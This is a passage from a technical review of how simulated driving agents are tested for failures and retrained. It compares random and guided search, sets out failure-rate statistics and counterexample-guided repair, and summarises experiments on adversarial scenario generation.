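Such faults can still matter in a large fleet. If 5,000 cars were in constant use, a fault that causes one failure per 5,000 years of use would cause about one failure a year across the fleet, and there might be many such faults. The model also counts a scraped bumper and a fatal crash as one failure each. Frankl and colleagues suggest applying it separately to failures of different severity.

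For a given number of tests, medium-sized regions contribute the most expected risk, because the tests will almost certainly hit the largest regions and the smallest add little even when missed. The expression $q(1-q)^t$ is highest when $q = 1/(t+1)$, where it equals about $0.37/t$. After 1,000 tests, a single region can therefore add at most about 0.037% to the expected rate. A hundred such regions could add 3.7%, so this limit is not much help to a tester who doesn't know how many regions there are.

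### Choosing where to test

So far, every test has been a draw from the operational distribution. Directed testing concentrates on the scenarios that testers think are most likely to cause failures. Even uniform random draws over wide ranges of speeds and gaps count as directed by this definition.

Let $d$ be the detection rate, the probability that one directed test hits a given failure region. With a single region, the expected failure rate after $t$ directed tests is $q(1-d)^t$, so directed testing does better than operational testing exactly when $d > q$. If a directed test takes more resources than an operational one, $d$ must exceed $q$ by a correspondingly larger margin.

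Testers often divide scenarios into categories, such as lane changes or pedestrian crossings, and give each category the same number of tests. Suppose there are 20 categories, 1,000 tests and one failure region with $q = 0.001$ that lies entirely within one category. Within each category, testers draw scenarios as they occur in real driving. Operational testing misses the region with probability 37%. The result of testing by category depends on how common the affected category is:

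- If it makes up 1% of real driving, the agent fails in a tenth of its scenarios, and 50 tests miss the region with a probability of only 0.5%.
- If it makes up half of real driving, the agent fails in 0.2% of its scenarios, and 50 tests miss the region with a probability of 90%. The other 950 tests are spent on categories that contain no failures.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general. Categories help when they direct more tests to rare situations where the agent is weak, and hurt when they take tests away from common situations where it is weak.

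When an agent has several failure regions, the method that finds more failures may not improve safety more. Frankl and colleagues describe the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and repairing minor problems while a serious one remains. In one example, a program has one failure region of 1% and five of 0.1%, and the target is a total failure rate of 1% or less. Directed testing uses six tests, one for each region, with a 50% chance of hitting each small region and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. It has a 97% chance of finding at least one region but only a 4% chance of reaching the target. Six operational tests have only a 9% chance of finding any region but a 6% chance of reaching the target.

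*Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) examines how the comparison changes as testing continues. It considers a population of programs, each with up to ten large failure regions of 0.2% and up to 20 small ones of 0.002%. On average, a program contains one large region and 18 small ones. Directed testing hits every region present with the same probability, 0.0135% per test. Its first test is slightly more likely to find a failure than the first operational test, but the expected improvement is about 13 times smaller than with operational testing.

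| Tests | Expected rate left, operational | Expected rate left, directed | Programs with a large region left after directed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% | 0.24% | 65% |
| 8,192 | 0.031% | 0.078% | 29% |
| 16,384 | 0.026% | 0.026% | 10.5% |
| 32,768 | 0.019% | 0.003% | 1.2% |

Operational testing is ahead until test 16,384. By then it has almost certainly removed the large regions and rarely hits the small ones, so directed testing overtakes it. After 32,768 tests, the average failure rate is more than six times lower with directed testing. However, 1.2% of the programs tested that way still have a large region, while practically none of the operationally tested ones do, so someone who wants to be sure of avoiding a very bad program might still prefer operational testing.

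In another of Pizza and Strigini's examples, operational testing gives a lower expected failure rate than directed testing for the first 39 tests, even though the directed testers know the location of all 52 possible failure regions and need only one test to check each. They don't know how large the regions are or which ones the program contains. The example is deliberately small, with large regions of 8%, and the directed testers have checked every region after 52 tests.

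All this favours using operational tests first to remove the common failures, then directed tests to find the rare ones that operational tests would almost never hit. Frankl and colleagues add that the best method depends on how many tests there will be, and that which method is best can change during testing without the testers knowing.

The $3/n$ bound, however, applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. Directed tests can support a statement about real driving if testers know how common each category is. The overall failure rate is the sum over categories

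$$\theta = \sum_{j} \theta_j P_j$$

where $P_j$ is the share of real driving in category $j$ and $\theta_j$ is the failure rate within it. Suppose pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles make up one scenario in 1,000. An agent that passes 3,000 tests of this kind has a rate below 0.1% within the category, so the category adds at most one in a million to the overall rate. Draws from the whole distribution would need about three million tests to include as many of these scenarios.

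The saving depends on knowing $P_j$, which is estimated from traffic data. Betschinske and colleagues explain that if the bounds on both factors each hold with 97.5% confidence, the bound on their product holds with at least 95%. The tester also has to cover the other categories, and the failure rates are still for driving in the simulator rather than on the road.

### When the repair is imperfect

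Complete repairs are a strong assumption even for ordinary software. Frankl and colleagues note that two programmers may respond to the same failure with different changes that remove different sets of failures. They assume a single perfect repair to keep the mathematics manageable, but consider this assumption unrealistic in many cases, especially for highly reliable programs.

The assumption is even weaker for a neural network. A programmer can often correct one condition in the code without changing the rest, but retraining adjusts numbers that the network uses in many scenarios, so its effects are hard to confine to one failure region. The share of the region that retraining removes may depend on which examples the engineers stored, how they varied them, how long they trained the network, and the random numbers used in training.

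Suppose engineers retrain after every failure, but each retraining removes only half of the failure region it was meant to repair. If a random test has a 1% chance of hitting the region, the first hit takes 100 tests on average. Hitting the remaining half takes another 200, the remaining quarter 400, and the remaining eighth 800. After 1,500 tests, the region still has a probability of about 0.06%, whereas a complete repair would have removed it after 100 tests on average. With partial repairs, the expected failure rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tests, so each tenfold reduction takes ten times as many tests as the one before. It would fall exponentially if repairs were complete.

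New failures are a greater problem. Suppose each retraining also creates failures with a total probability of 0.02%. For the agent with one large region and ten small ones, repairing the large region still helps a lot, since it removes 1% and adds 0.02%. But each small region has a probability of only 0.01%, so every later repair adds twice as much as it removes. Engineers would keep finding and repairing failures while the agent became slightly worse each time, and rerunning the stored failures would not reveal this.

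In general, if regions of size $q_i$ remain and each repair adds failures of total probability $c$, the expected change in the failure rate from one more test is

$$-\sum_i q_i^2 + c\sum_i q_i$$

A test hits region $i$ with probability $q_i$, and the repair then removes $q_i$ from the total failure probability, which gives the first term. The second term is the probability of any failure multiplied by $c$, the failure probability that a repair adds. The loop helps on average only while the typical region it hits is larger than $c$, which is one reason to stop retraining before the tests stop finding failures. Experiments on forgetting are needed to measure $c$ for a driving agent, and data mixing is meant to keep it small.

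Retraining can also repair failure regions that no test has hit. If this is common, the model underestimates how much the loop of testing and retraining helps. For example, an agent that learns to brake earlier for one hidden pedestrian may also brake earlier for cyclists. The self-play agents eventually learned to merge around an obstruction without any targeted training.

The remaining assumptions are easier to deal with. If the traffic is partly random, the tester can treat the random numbers as part of the scenario. If a scenario fails for two reasons, repairing one leaves the other, so the agent will need another test and repair. Whether testers notice every failure depends on the criterion for failure, as with the agent that learned to drive around red lights.

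### Whether the repairs ever end

Even if each retraining fixes all the failures stored so far, new ones could keep appearing. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) study whether a loop that repairs a model after each counterexample must end. A counterexample is an input for which the model breaks a stated requirement.

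Let $\theta$ now stand for the model's adjustable numbers and $J(\theta)$ for how badly it does its ordinary task. The requirement holds for input $x$ if $g(\theta, x) \ge 0$. After finding counterexamples $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the repair step solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\theta, x_i) \ge 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N$$

The loop ends when the search finds no further counterexample. If the search is guaranteed to find every counterexample, the repaired model then meets the requirement for every allowed input. Random testing provides no such guarantee, since it can always miss a failure.

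Boetius and colleagues show that the answer depends on the model, the range of inputs and the kind of counterexample the search returns. A ReLU, the most common building block in these networks, leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for all others.

| Model | Allowed inputs | Counterexample returned | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded, with flat sides | The worst one | Yes |
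| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | A fixed range for each input | The worst one | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | The worst one | Unknown |
| ReLU network | Unbounded | The worst one | No |
| Any model, even a linear one | Bounded or unbounded | Any one | No |

The positive results also assume that the requirement is linear. For a linear model, the worst violation occurs at a corner of the set of allowed inputs. If there are four inputs, each limited to a range, this set has 16 corners. Once the loop has repaired a corner, every later version has to satisfy the requirement there, so the loop ends after at most 16 repairs. A single neuron behaves similarly, because its output only rises or only falls as any one input increases. In a larger network, the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the set and move after every repair, so this argument no longer works.

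The proof that the loop may never end if the counterexamples are arbitrary uses a model with a single adjustable number, $\theta$. The model takes an input $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs $\theta - x$, which must never be negative. For example, $x$ could be how hard the agent needs to brake in a scenario, and $\theta$ how hard it always brakes. The correct answer is $\theta = 1$, but the repair step chooses the smallest value that handles all the counterexamples found so far.

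The model starts at $\theta = 0$. The search happens to return $x = 1/6$, and the repair raises $\theta$ to 1/6. The next counterexamples are 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3, and each time the repair raises $\theta$ to just that value. The sequence continues as

$$x_N = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{N+2}$$

Each of these is a real failure and each repair succeeds, but $\theta$ never reaches 1/2, so the model still fails on more than half of all inputs however long the loop runs. If the search had returned the worst counterexample, $x = 1$, one repair would have been enough.

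Random tests do much better here than this unlucky sequence. If a tester draws $x$ uniformly between 0 and 1, $\theta$ always equals the highest value drawn so far, and the expected failure rate after $N$ tests is $1/(N+1)$. Reaching an expected rate of 0.1% takes 999 tests. The rate eventually falls below any target above zero but never reaches zero, so the loop has no natural end. Each repair removes half of the remaining failures on average, so the rate falls as slowly as with the partial repairs above.

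When inputs are unbounded, the cycle of search and repair may never end. In the construction that Boetius and colleagues use, each repair moves the model's parameter beyond the latest counterexample, and the search then finds another one further out. This repeats forever, although a correct solution exists in the opposite direction. The problem matters less for driving, because speeds and distances in a simulator are limited. The result for arbitrary counterexamples is more relevant, because a random test returns whichever failure it happens to find.

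None of this caused much trouble in the experiments. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks that recognize handwritten digits, advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, predict whether particles will collide, and look up entries in a database. They compared a search that returns the worst counterexample with one that stops at the first it finds. Using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of repair steps, but they took so long to find that stopping at the first was usually faster for the digit and aircraft networks. Repairing the digit network was faster still when they began with a quick search that can miss counterexamples and switched to a complete search once the quick one found no more.

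For simple linear models in the database task, Boetius and colleagues presented a method guaranteed to find a repair if one exists. Under the stricter of two accuracy requirements, it succeeded for 72% of the models, so no values of the adjustable numbers would have worked for the other 28%. The better of two counterexample-guided methods succeeded for only 58%, so it missed some repairs that existed. Similarly, a driving agent's network may be unable to represent a policy that handles every stored failure, or training may not find such a policy even if one exists.

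The networks in these experiments were also small. The aircraft networks have five inputs and 300 hidden units, and the requirement concerns a single output, so an exhaustive search is possible. A driving agent's crash, however, usually results from many decisions in a row.

### Extending the repair to a whole drive

Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, adapt the loop to agents that act over time. Here a counterexample is a starting state from which the agent eventually does something unsafe. Its safety value is the lowest score at any moment of the run:

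$$V(s_0) = \min_{t} c(s_t)$$

The score $c$ is negative in an unsafe state. In the car-following case, it could be the gap minus two metres, making $V$ negative if the follower ever comes closer than that. Calculating $V$ exactly requires a full simulation each time the policy changes. Calculating how each of the policy's numbers affects $V$ is also numerically unstable, because early actions influence all the later ones. A second network, the safety critic, therefore learns to predict $V$ from the starting state.

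The critic can be wrong, so the method repairs it together with the agent. It first trains the critic until it correctly predicts that the known counterexamples are unsafe. It then trains the agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the critic's predictions for those starting states above zero. If any of those starting states still leads to an unsafe state in simulation, the method repeats both steps.

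This procedure can undo its own repairs. After the first repair, the critic trains on the new agent's behaviour and may stop rating the original policy as unsafe. The agent can then return to that policy, and the cycle repeats. Boetius and Leue propose keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data, much as the main loop keeps its old counterexamples. They present the method without experiments. Storing old runs prevents this cycle but does not guarantee that the search for new counterexamples will ever end.

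## Experiments on finding failures by random and by guided search

Guided search uses earlier runs to pick tests that should be more likely than random ones to make the agent fail. In some experiments it found its first failure hundreds of times faster than random sampling, and in others it was slower. Many of the failures it found were repeats or crashes the agent could not have prevented.

### How guided search works

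One method uses a learned predictor, a program that estimates how likely the agent is to fail in a given scenario. In the car-following example, a tester could draw 1,000 random combinations of speeds and gaps, rank them with the predictor in a fraction of a second, and simulate only the one ranked most likely to cause a failure. But the predictor must be trained on recorded failures, and a good agent produces few.

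Evolutionary search starts with a batch of random scenarios and scores each run, for instance by its lowest time to collision. It keeps the most dangerous scenarios, combines pairs of them (perhaps taking the speeds from one and the gap from the other), makes small random changes, and runs the new batch. This works only if the score worsens gradually as the agent gets closer to failing. If every run without a crash scores the same, the search has no basis for choosing which scenarios to keep.

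An adversary trained by reinforcement learning acts during the run. It might control the leading car's acceleration ten times a second and receive a reward when the car behind crashes. Kuutti and colleagues used a similar lead car to expose failures in two networks that had seemed safe. Because the adversary reacts to the agent, it can find manoeuvres that four starting values cannot describe.

An adversary that tries to cause a crash can nearly always do so, for example by swerving into the agent's lane at the last moment. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore penalize the adversary for every improbable disturbance, such as an unusual gust of wind or sensor error, so that it looks for the most likely path to a failure. They used the method on a system that prevents aircraft collisions, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended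 it to cars.

Adaptive multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure through a chain of less rare events. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, use it with time to collision as the score. A version that keeps a tenth of the scenarios at each level works like this:

1. Draw scenarios from the operational distribution and run them.
2. Set a threshold so that the most dangerous tenth of the runs fall below it.
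3. Discard the other scenarios and replace them with copies of the dangerous ones.
4. Change each copy slightly at random. Reject any change that takes the scenario back above the threshold, and reject some of those that make it less probable in real driving.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the failure criterion.

If the thresholds are $L_1 > L_2 > \dots > L_K$, with $L_K$ as the failure criterion and $L_0$ infinite, the failure rate is

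$$F = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(\text{TTC} < L_k \mid \text{TTC} < L_{k-1})$$

Four levels, each reached by one in ten scenarios from the level before, give a failure rate of one in 10,000. To estimate such a rate with a typical error of 10%, plain random testing needs about a million runs, enough to see 100 failures. Splitting would need about 14,400 runs if the scenarios at each level were independent, but many are altered copies of the same scenario, so the real saving is smaller. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners already use similar methods but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

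### A failure in five runs instead of a thousand

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) was an early demonstration that search guided by a learned predictor can find failures in far fewer runs than random sampling. It tested five agents in the racing simulator TORCS, where each scenario was a randomly generated track and hitting a wall counted as a failure. For the median agent, random sampling took 1,000 runs on average to find a failure, and guided search took 5. This cut the time from 2.7 hours to about one minute, plus five minutes to train the predictor. Across the five agents, the averages ranged from 200 to 2,700 runs for random sampling and from 3 to 11 for guided search.

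The gap was larger for a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. Random search took a median of 110,000 runs to find a failure, while guided search took 33. The agent had trained for fewer than 300,000 runs. A tester who ran 300,000 random tests would still have had about a 7% chance of finding no failure.

An agent that fails once in 110,000 runs produces too few failures to train a predictor. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from the agent's own training, because its earlier, weaker versions had failed much more often. The predictor learned to estimate the chance of failure from the scenario, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration. The search depended only on how the predictor ranked the scenarios, so it would pick the same ones even if every estimate were 100 times too high.

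The method assumes that the final agent fails in situations similar to those where earlier versions failed. Suppose early versions of a car-following agent crashed at short gaps, while the final version handles those but reacts too late when a lead car far ahead brakes gently. A predictor trained on the early crashes would keep choosing short gaps. This is a particular risk in a test-and-retrain loop, because retraining is meant to remove the failures the predictor learned from.

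A simpler search in the same experiments had this problem. It reran the starting positions that had caused failures during training, and for the median humanoid agent it needed about 10,000 runs to find a failure, far fewer than random sampling. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those positions while still failing from others, so the search had to draw starting positions at random instead.

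The number of runs before the first failure also doesn't measure how varied the failures are. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with a perfect predictor, the fastest strategy is to run the single most failure-prone scenario repeatedly until the agent fails, which would be useless for finding a second failure region. Their search picks the most dangerous scenario from a fresh random sample each time, which spreads the tests out somewhat.

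### Where random search does well

Later driving studies have also found advantages for guided search. In *SafePlanner* (2026), the guided method found ten faults in driving software, while random testing found four. But the advantage depends on whether the search has a useful signal to follow.

In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) compared random sampling with four existing methods and their own, Prior Random Testing. Of the existing methods, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz alter earlier tests, QD is an evolutionary search, and G-Model trains a program to generate tests. The methods were tried on well-trained agents that balanced a pole on a cart, landed a spacecraft, drove an underpowered car out of a valley, or walked as a humanoid. These agents had failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. The table gives the average number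 of tests to the first failure over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Pole on cart | Spacecraft | Car in valley | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

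Random sampling beat all four existing methods in the first two tasks, although the margins with the spacecraft were small. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which three of the four methods use to guide their search. Every successful run with the pole earns exactly 500 points, so the reward can't be used to tell which successes were close to failure. With the spacecraft, many safe landings also earn low rewards and lead the search away from failures. In the valley, low-reward runs surround the failure region, and MDPFuzz found a failure after only 96 tests.

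Even that result is less impressive than it looks, because the table leaves out the 2,000 random tests, all passed by the agent, that MDPFuzz and CureFuzz started with. With those included, MDPFuzz needed about 2,100 tests, almost as many as random sampling. Collecting 2,000 random passes in the valley would also have found about one failure on average.

Prior Random Testing still uses randomness, but places new tests in the largest gaps between earlier ones. It also starts where a person would expect the task to be hardest, for instance at high initial speeds. It needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random sampling. In the valley, the expected location was slightly wrong, which slowed the search, and on the humanoid its lead over CureFuzz and QD could be due to chance. Lin and colleagues did not test a driving agent. A tester could apply the same idea to car-following by starting with short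 gaps and large differences in speed, but those scenarios include many crashes that no driver could avoid.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) compared a genetic algorithm with random search on two driving agents on a simulated two-lane highway. It first trained an adversary to drive another car so that the agent would crash. It then replayed the adversary's successful manoeuvres from new starting positions, lanes and speeds, chosen by either the genetic algorithm or a random generator. For one of the agents, the genetic algorithm found 31% more failures than random search. The number of distinct failure patterns matters more for retraining, and across both agents the genetic algorithm found only about 10% more of these, a difference that was not statistically significant.

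Humeniuk and colleagues repeated each experiment at least ten times, which may be too few to detect a small difference. The random generator also had an advantage, because it varied manoeuvres that a trained adversary had already found. When a random generator also chose the other car's actions, it found clearly fewer failures than a genetic algorithm. Random search seems good at exploring around a known failure but poor at finding a long sequence of actions that leads to one.

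Which of two guided methods works better can also depend on the task. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, compared a trained adversary with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the most successful earlier tests. They did not include random sampling. The system under test was a rule-based cruise control that could also change lanes. In 1,000 simulations with a single-lane line of cars, the adversary caused 104 failures on average and the cross-entropy method 528. On a multi-lane road, the adversary caused 155 and the cross-entropy method 118. However, the adversary's simulations took more than three times as long on that road, so the cross-entropy method still found about 2.5 times as many failures per hour of computing.

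### Unavoidable and repeated failures

The main objection to guided search is that it may find many failures that are of little use to engineers. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on either side. They counted a failure when the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. They used adaptive stress testing to find 25 failures, and all 25 were of the same kind. In each, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

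The adversary's reward helps to explain this. The adversary lost 10,000 points for a run without a failure, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian, so improbable movements were worthwhile if they produced a failure. The reward did not depend on who was to blame, and it did not encourage the adversary to look for other ways to cause a failure once it had found one.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, found similar problems with a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulator, a car cuts in ahead of the truck while random noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which puts its collision rate below about 0.15% for that kind of noise. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6%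 of 300 runs. But these collisions mostly repeated one pattern and required much less probable noise than the collisions a second method found.

That method trains a diffusion model, which generates new examples resembling its training data, on the most dangerous 30% of earlier runs, and then repeats the process with the model's own output. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied. Four were unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could, and the driving software was to blame for the other five.

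Guided search can also need a lot of tuning. Warner and colleagues tried 15 configurations of adaptive stress testing, at 300 runs each, before the main experiment. This tuning took more than twice as many runs as the random test. A learning rate about three times higher or six times lower than the default cut the share of collisions from 96% to 3%.

Repeated scenarios can also inflate published results. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of reported scenarios in which only four were distinct. Another 48 differed from those four only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

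Researchers have responded by changing the adversary's reward. Corso and colleagues tried one based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance and reacting when that distance is lost. A collision counted only if the car had broken those rules for a large enough part of the run. Most collisions found with the original reward were not the car's fault, but with the new reward the car had broken the rules in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run.

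In a separate experiment, the adversary received a reward for finding failures that differed from earlier ones. Of the 25 failures it then found at the crosswalk, four involved the car braking too little for a pedestrian and six involved the second car following too closely. In the other 15, pedestrians still walked up to the car.

Another response is to limit what the adversary may do. Chang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the adversary stays safe itself. Humeniuk and colleagues require it to leave the agent enough room when it cuts in or brakes. In the same lane, the minimum distance in metres is

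$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_F^2 - v_L^2}{10} + 0.2\,v_F + 5$$

where $v_F$ is the agent's speed and $v_L$ the adversary's, in metres per second. The first term assumes that both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the second allows 0.2 seconds for the agent to react. If the adversary cuts in at 20 metres per second ahead of an agent travelling at 30, it must leave at least 61 metres. Otherwise the crash is invalid and costs the adversary reward. Under this rule, an adversary that earned its bonus only for valid crashes found more of them than one that earned it for any crash.

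*An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) applies a simpler limit to pedestrians. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs 12 metres to stop, so the paper excludes pedestrians who step out closer than that. Simulated pedestrians that timed their crossing by the car's position produced twice as many usable tests as randomly moving ones. The car drove at a constant speed and never braked, so the result measures how often dangerous situations arose, not how often a driving agent failed.

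Such rules can also reject failures worth repairing, because a car may follow every rule and still hit a pedestrian whom a more cautious driver would have avoided. A more direct way to check whether a failure was avoidable is to find another driver that succeeds in the same scenario, as Dagdanov and colleagues did with the Intelligent Driver Model. Lin and colleagues provide separate agents to confirm that the failed tests in three of their four tasks can be solved. But if the second driver also crashes, a better one might still have succeeded.

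### From failures found to a failure rate

These experiments measure how quickly a method finds failures in one simulator. The truck's 94.6% depends on the adversary as much as on the truck, and it does not estimate how often the truck would crash on a road. To get a failure rate from guided tests, a tester has to correct for how much more often each scenario appears in the tests than in real driving.

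Importance weights make this correction. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in the operational distribution and $h(x)$ its probability under the search. If $c_i$ is 1 when the agent fails test $i$ and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate after $n$ tests is

$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{h(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Suppose hidden pedestrians appear in one real scenario in 1,000 but in half of the search's tests. Each failure with a hidden pedestrian then has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If the agent fails 50 of 1,000 tests, always with a hidden pedestrian, it fails 5% of the tests, but its estimated failure rate in real scenarios is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.01%.

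The tester must know $h$, and the search must have some chance of choosing every scenario in which the agent fails. An adversary that repeats one pattern leaves the other failures almost untested. If the search very rarely draws a certain kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, then jump when such a failure appears because its weight is very large.

Uesato and colleagues therefore spread their tests more widely when estimating a failure rate than when looking for a first failure. They make $h$ proportional to $p$ times the square root of the predicted chance of failure. In the racing simulator, this method needed 750 runs to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of attempts, while random sampling needed 11,000. This reduction of about 15-fold was far smaller than the 200-fold reduction for finding one failure. They also suggest running random tests alongside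 the guided ones, which protects against a bad predictor and at worst doubles the number of runs.

Better estimates also help engineers choose between versions of an agent. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

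Norden and colleagues estimated a failure rate for OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, on a simulated motorway with five other vehicles and varying weather. They counted a time to collision below 0.1 seconds as a failure, which occurred in about one in 10,000 ten-second runs, or once every 2,000 km. For events this rare, multilevel splitting reduced the variance of the estimate up to tenfold compared with the same number of random runs, but random sampling was more precise for events more common than about one in 1,000. The failures clustered around direct sunlight and heavy rain. Norden and colleagues also built a learned generator from the failures, which cut the variance about a hundredfold.

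The rate of one failure per 2,000 km still applies only to the simulation. Most cars with OpenPilot also had radar, which the simulator could not reproduce, and the behaviour of the other vehicles came from a model of human drivers. Importance weights correct for the choice of tests but not for errors in the simulator or in $p$. If heavy rain were twice as common on real roads as in the model, the failures it causes would also be about twice as common. Warner and colleagues based the noise on the largest errors that a safety specification would allow instead of trying to match real conditions, so even a correctly weighted rate would describe a truck whose sensors only just met that specification.

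## Experiments on retraining and how far failures fall

In the main experiments, agents failed less often after retraining, but they usually improved less in new scenarios than in the ones they had practised. Most retrained agents still failed in several percent of the new scenarios, and some failed in almost a third.

### The whole loop with one car behind another

Dagdanov and colleagues ran the complete loop on their car-following agent and compared five ways of choosing the tests, including plain random sampling. Each agent first trained on uniformly random scenarios, then went through three rounds of 8,192 tests followed by retraining. Half of the retraining runs started from stored tests.

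All five agents then drove in the same 1,000 dangerous scenarios, chosen because the time to collision had dropped below five seconds. The agent tested on an evenly spaced grid collided in 328 of them, and the agent tested with random sampling in 182. The agents tested with guided search collided less often, with 137 collisions for Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of earlier results to pick the next test, 105 for the cross-entropy method and 27 for multilevel splitting. The Intelligent Driver Model had no collisions.

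Multilevel splitting led to 85% fewer collisions than random sampling, but the choice of test scenarios probably exaggerates the difference. Dagdanov and colleagues collected the 1,000 scenarios by running the three guided methods on the retrained agents. Agents trained with those methods had already trained on the kind of scenario that the methods tend to find. Weaker agents also get into more dangerous situations, so they may have contributed more of the scenarios, which would make their own results look worse. Fresh random scenarios, or a search method that none of the agents had trained with, would have made a fairer test.

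The result for random sampling is also weak evidence about retraining on randomly found failures. The store held the tests the agent passed as well as those it failed, so the agent tested with random sampling did half its practice on new random scenarios and half on old ones, which is close to ordinary domain randomization. To test the loop directly, Dagdanov and colleagues would have had to store only the failures.

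The grid probably did worst because it was coarse. With four parameters, 8,192 points allow only nine or ten values of each, so neighbouring values of the gap between the cars differ by at least 12 metres. If the grid stays the same in every round, it also adds no new scenarios to the store.

Dagdanov and colleagues give no collision count for the 1,000 scenarios before retraining, so those results compare the search methods but don't show how many failures the loop removed. In uniform random scenarios, however, they found fewer collisions after each round. They repeated the evaluation on the dangerous scenarios with five random seeds (starting values for the random number generator) but don't describe repeating the training. Some of the difference between methods, especially between 105 and 137 collisions, could therefore come from chance variation in training.

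The tests also took more simulation than the training. Three batches of 8,192 runs, each up to 250 steps long, add up to as many as about six million steps, while each agent trained for 1.2 million. The comparison between search methods is fair in this respect because each method had the same number of tests. But the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would have done if Dagdanov and colleagues had used the testing steps for training instead.

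Judging repairs by near misses can be misleading. The Intelligent Driver Model never crashed, but its average time to collision was lower than that of the trained agents. A tester who looked only at that average would have ranked it below agents that crashed up to 328 times.

### Retraining against an opponent

Other early work tested and repaired agents differently. Kuutti and colleagues used a trained lead car to expose failures. Later, in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) retrained two camera-guided cars against the adversary that had made them fail, and reported fewer collisions and departures from the road. In *DeFIX*, Dagdanov, Eksen and colleagues (2022) left the original agent unchanged and trained a second agent on a reconstructed failure, in which a stationary vehicle blocked the road.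 A separate program learned when to switch between the two agents. They trained and tested the system in the same simulated town. CAT (2023) alters recorded traffic during training so that another vehicle threatens the agent. Later researchers often use it as a baseline.

Retraining against a single opponent can produce a perfect score that is hard to interpret. In *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella began with an agent that had learned to drive on a two-lane highway behind a rule-based car. The agent never failed in tests behind that kind of car, but it crashed in 39% of runs when the car in front chose its manoeuvres at random. They then trained ten adversaries to drive the car in front, and these caused a crash in 95% of runs on average.

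Doreste and colleagues froze the strongest adversary, which had caused a crash in every test, and retrained the agent against it. They repeated the retraining ten times, with 2,000 runs each time. None of the ten retrained agents failed against this adversary from new random starting positions, mainly because they had learned to slow down.

The repeated training makes luck an unlikely explanation. But the adversary was also frozen, so it couldn't adapt to exploit another weakness once the agent had learned to avoid the first. Doreste and colleagues report no tests of the retrained agents against their nine other trained adversaries or their random one. The original agent had a perfect record against one kind of driver but crashed in 39% of runs against another. In a full test-and-retrain loop, the next step would be to train a new adversary against the retrained agent.

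### Practised scenarios and new ones

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, measured improvement separately on scenes used for tuning and on new scenes. Their generator selects a few vehicles in a recorded street scene and gives them new paths that endanger the car under test but stay close to how real traffic moves. They split the scenes into a tuning set and a test set, and used failures from the tuning set to adjust a rule-based planner.

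In the tuning scenes, the planner's failures disappeared at the lower of two levels of aggression and fell by 43% at the higher level. In the test scenes, which came from the same generator, failures fell by 30% to 37.5%. Guo and colleagues had also used the tuning scenes to choose the experiment's settings, which makes the results on those scenes look better.

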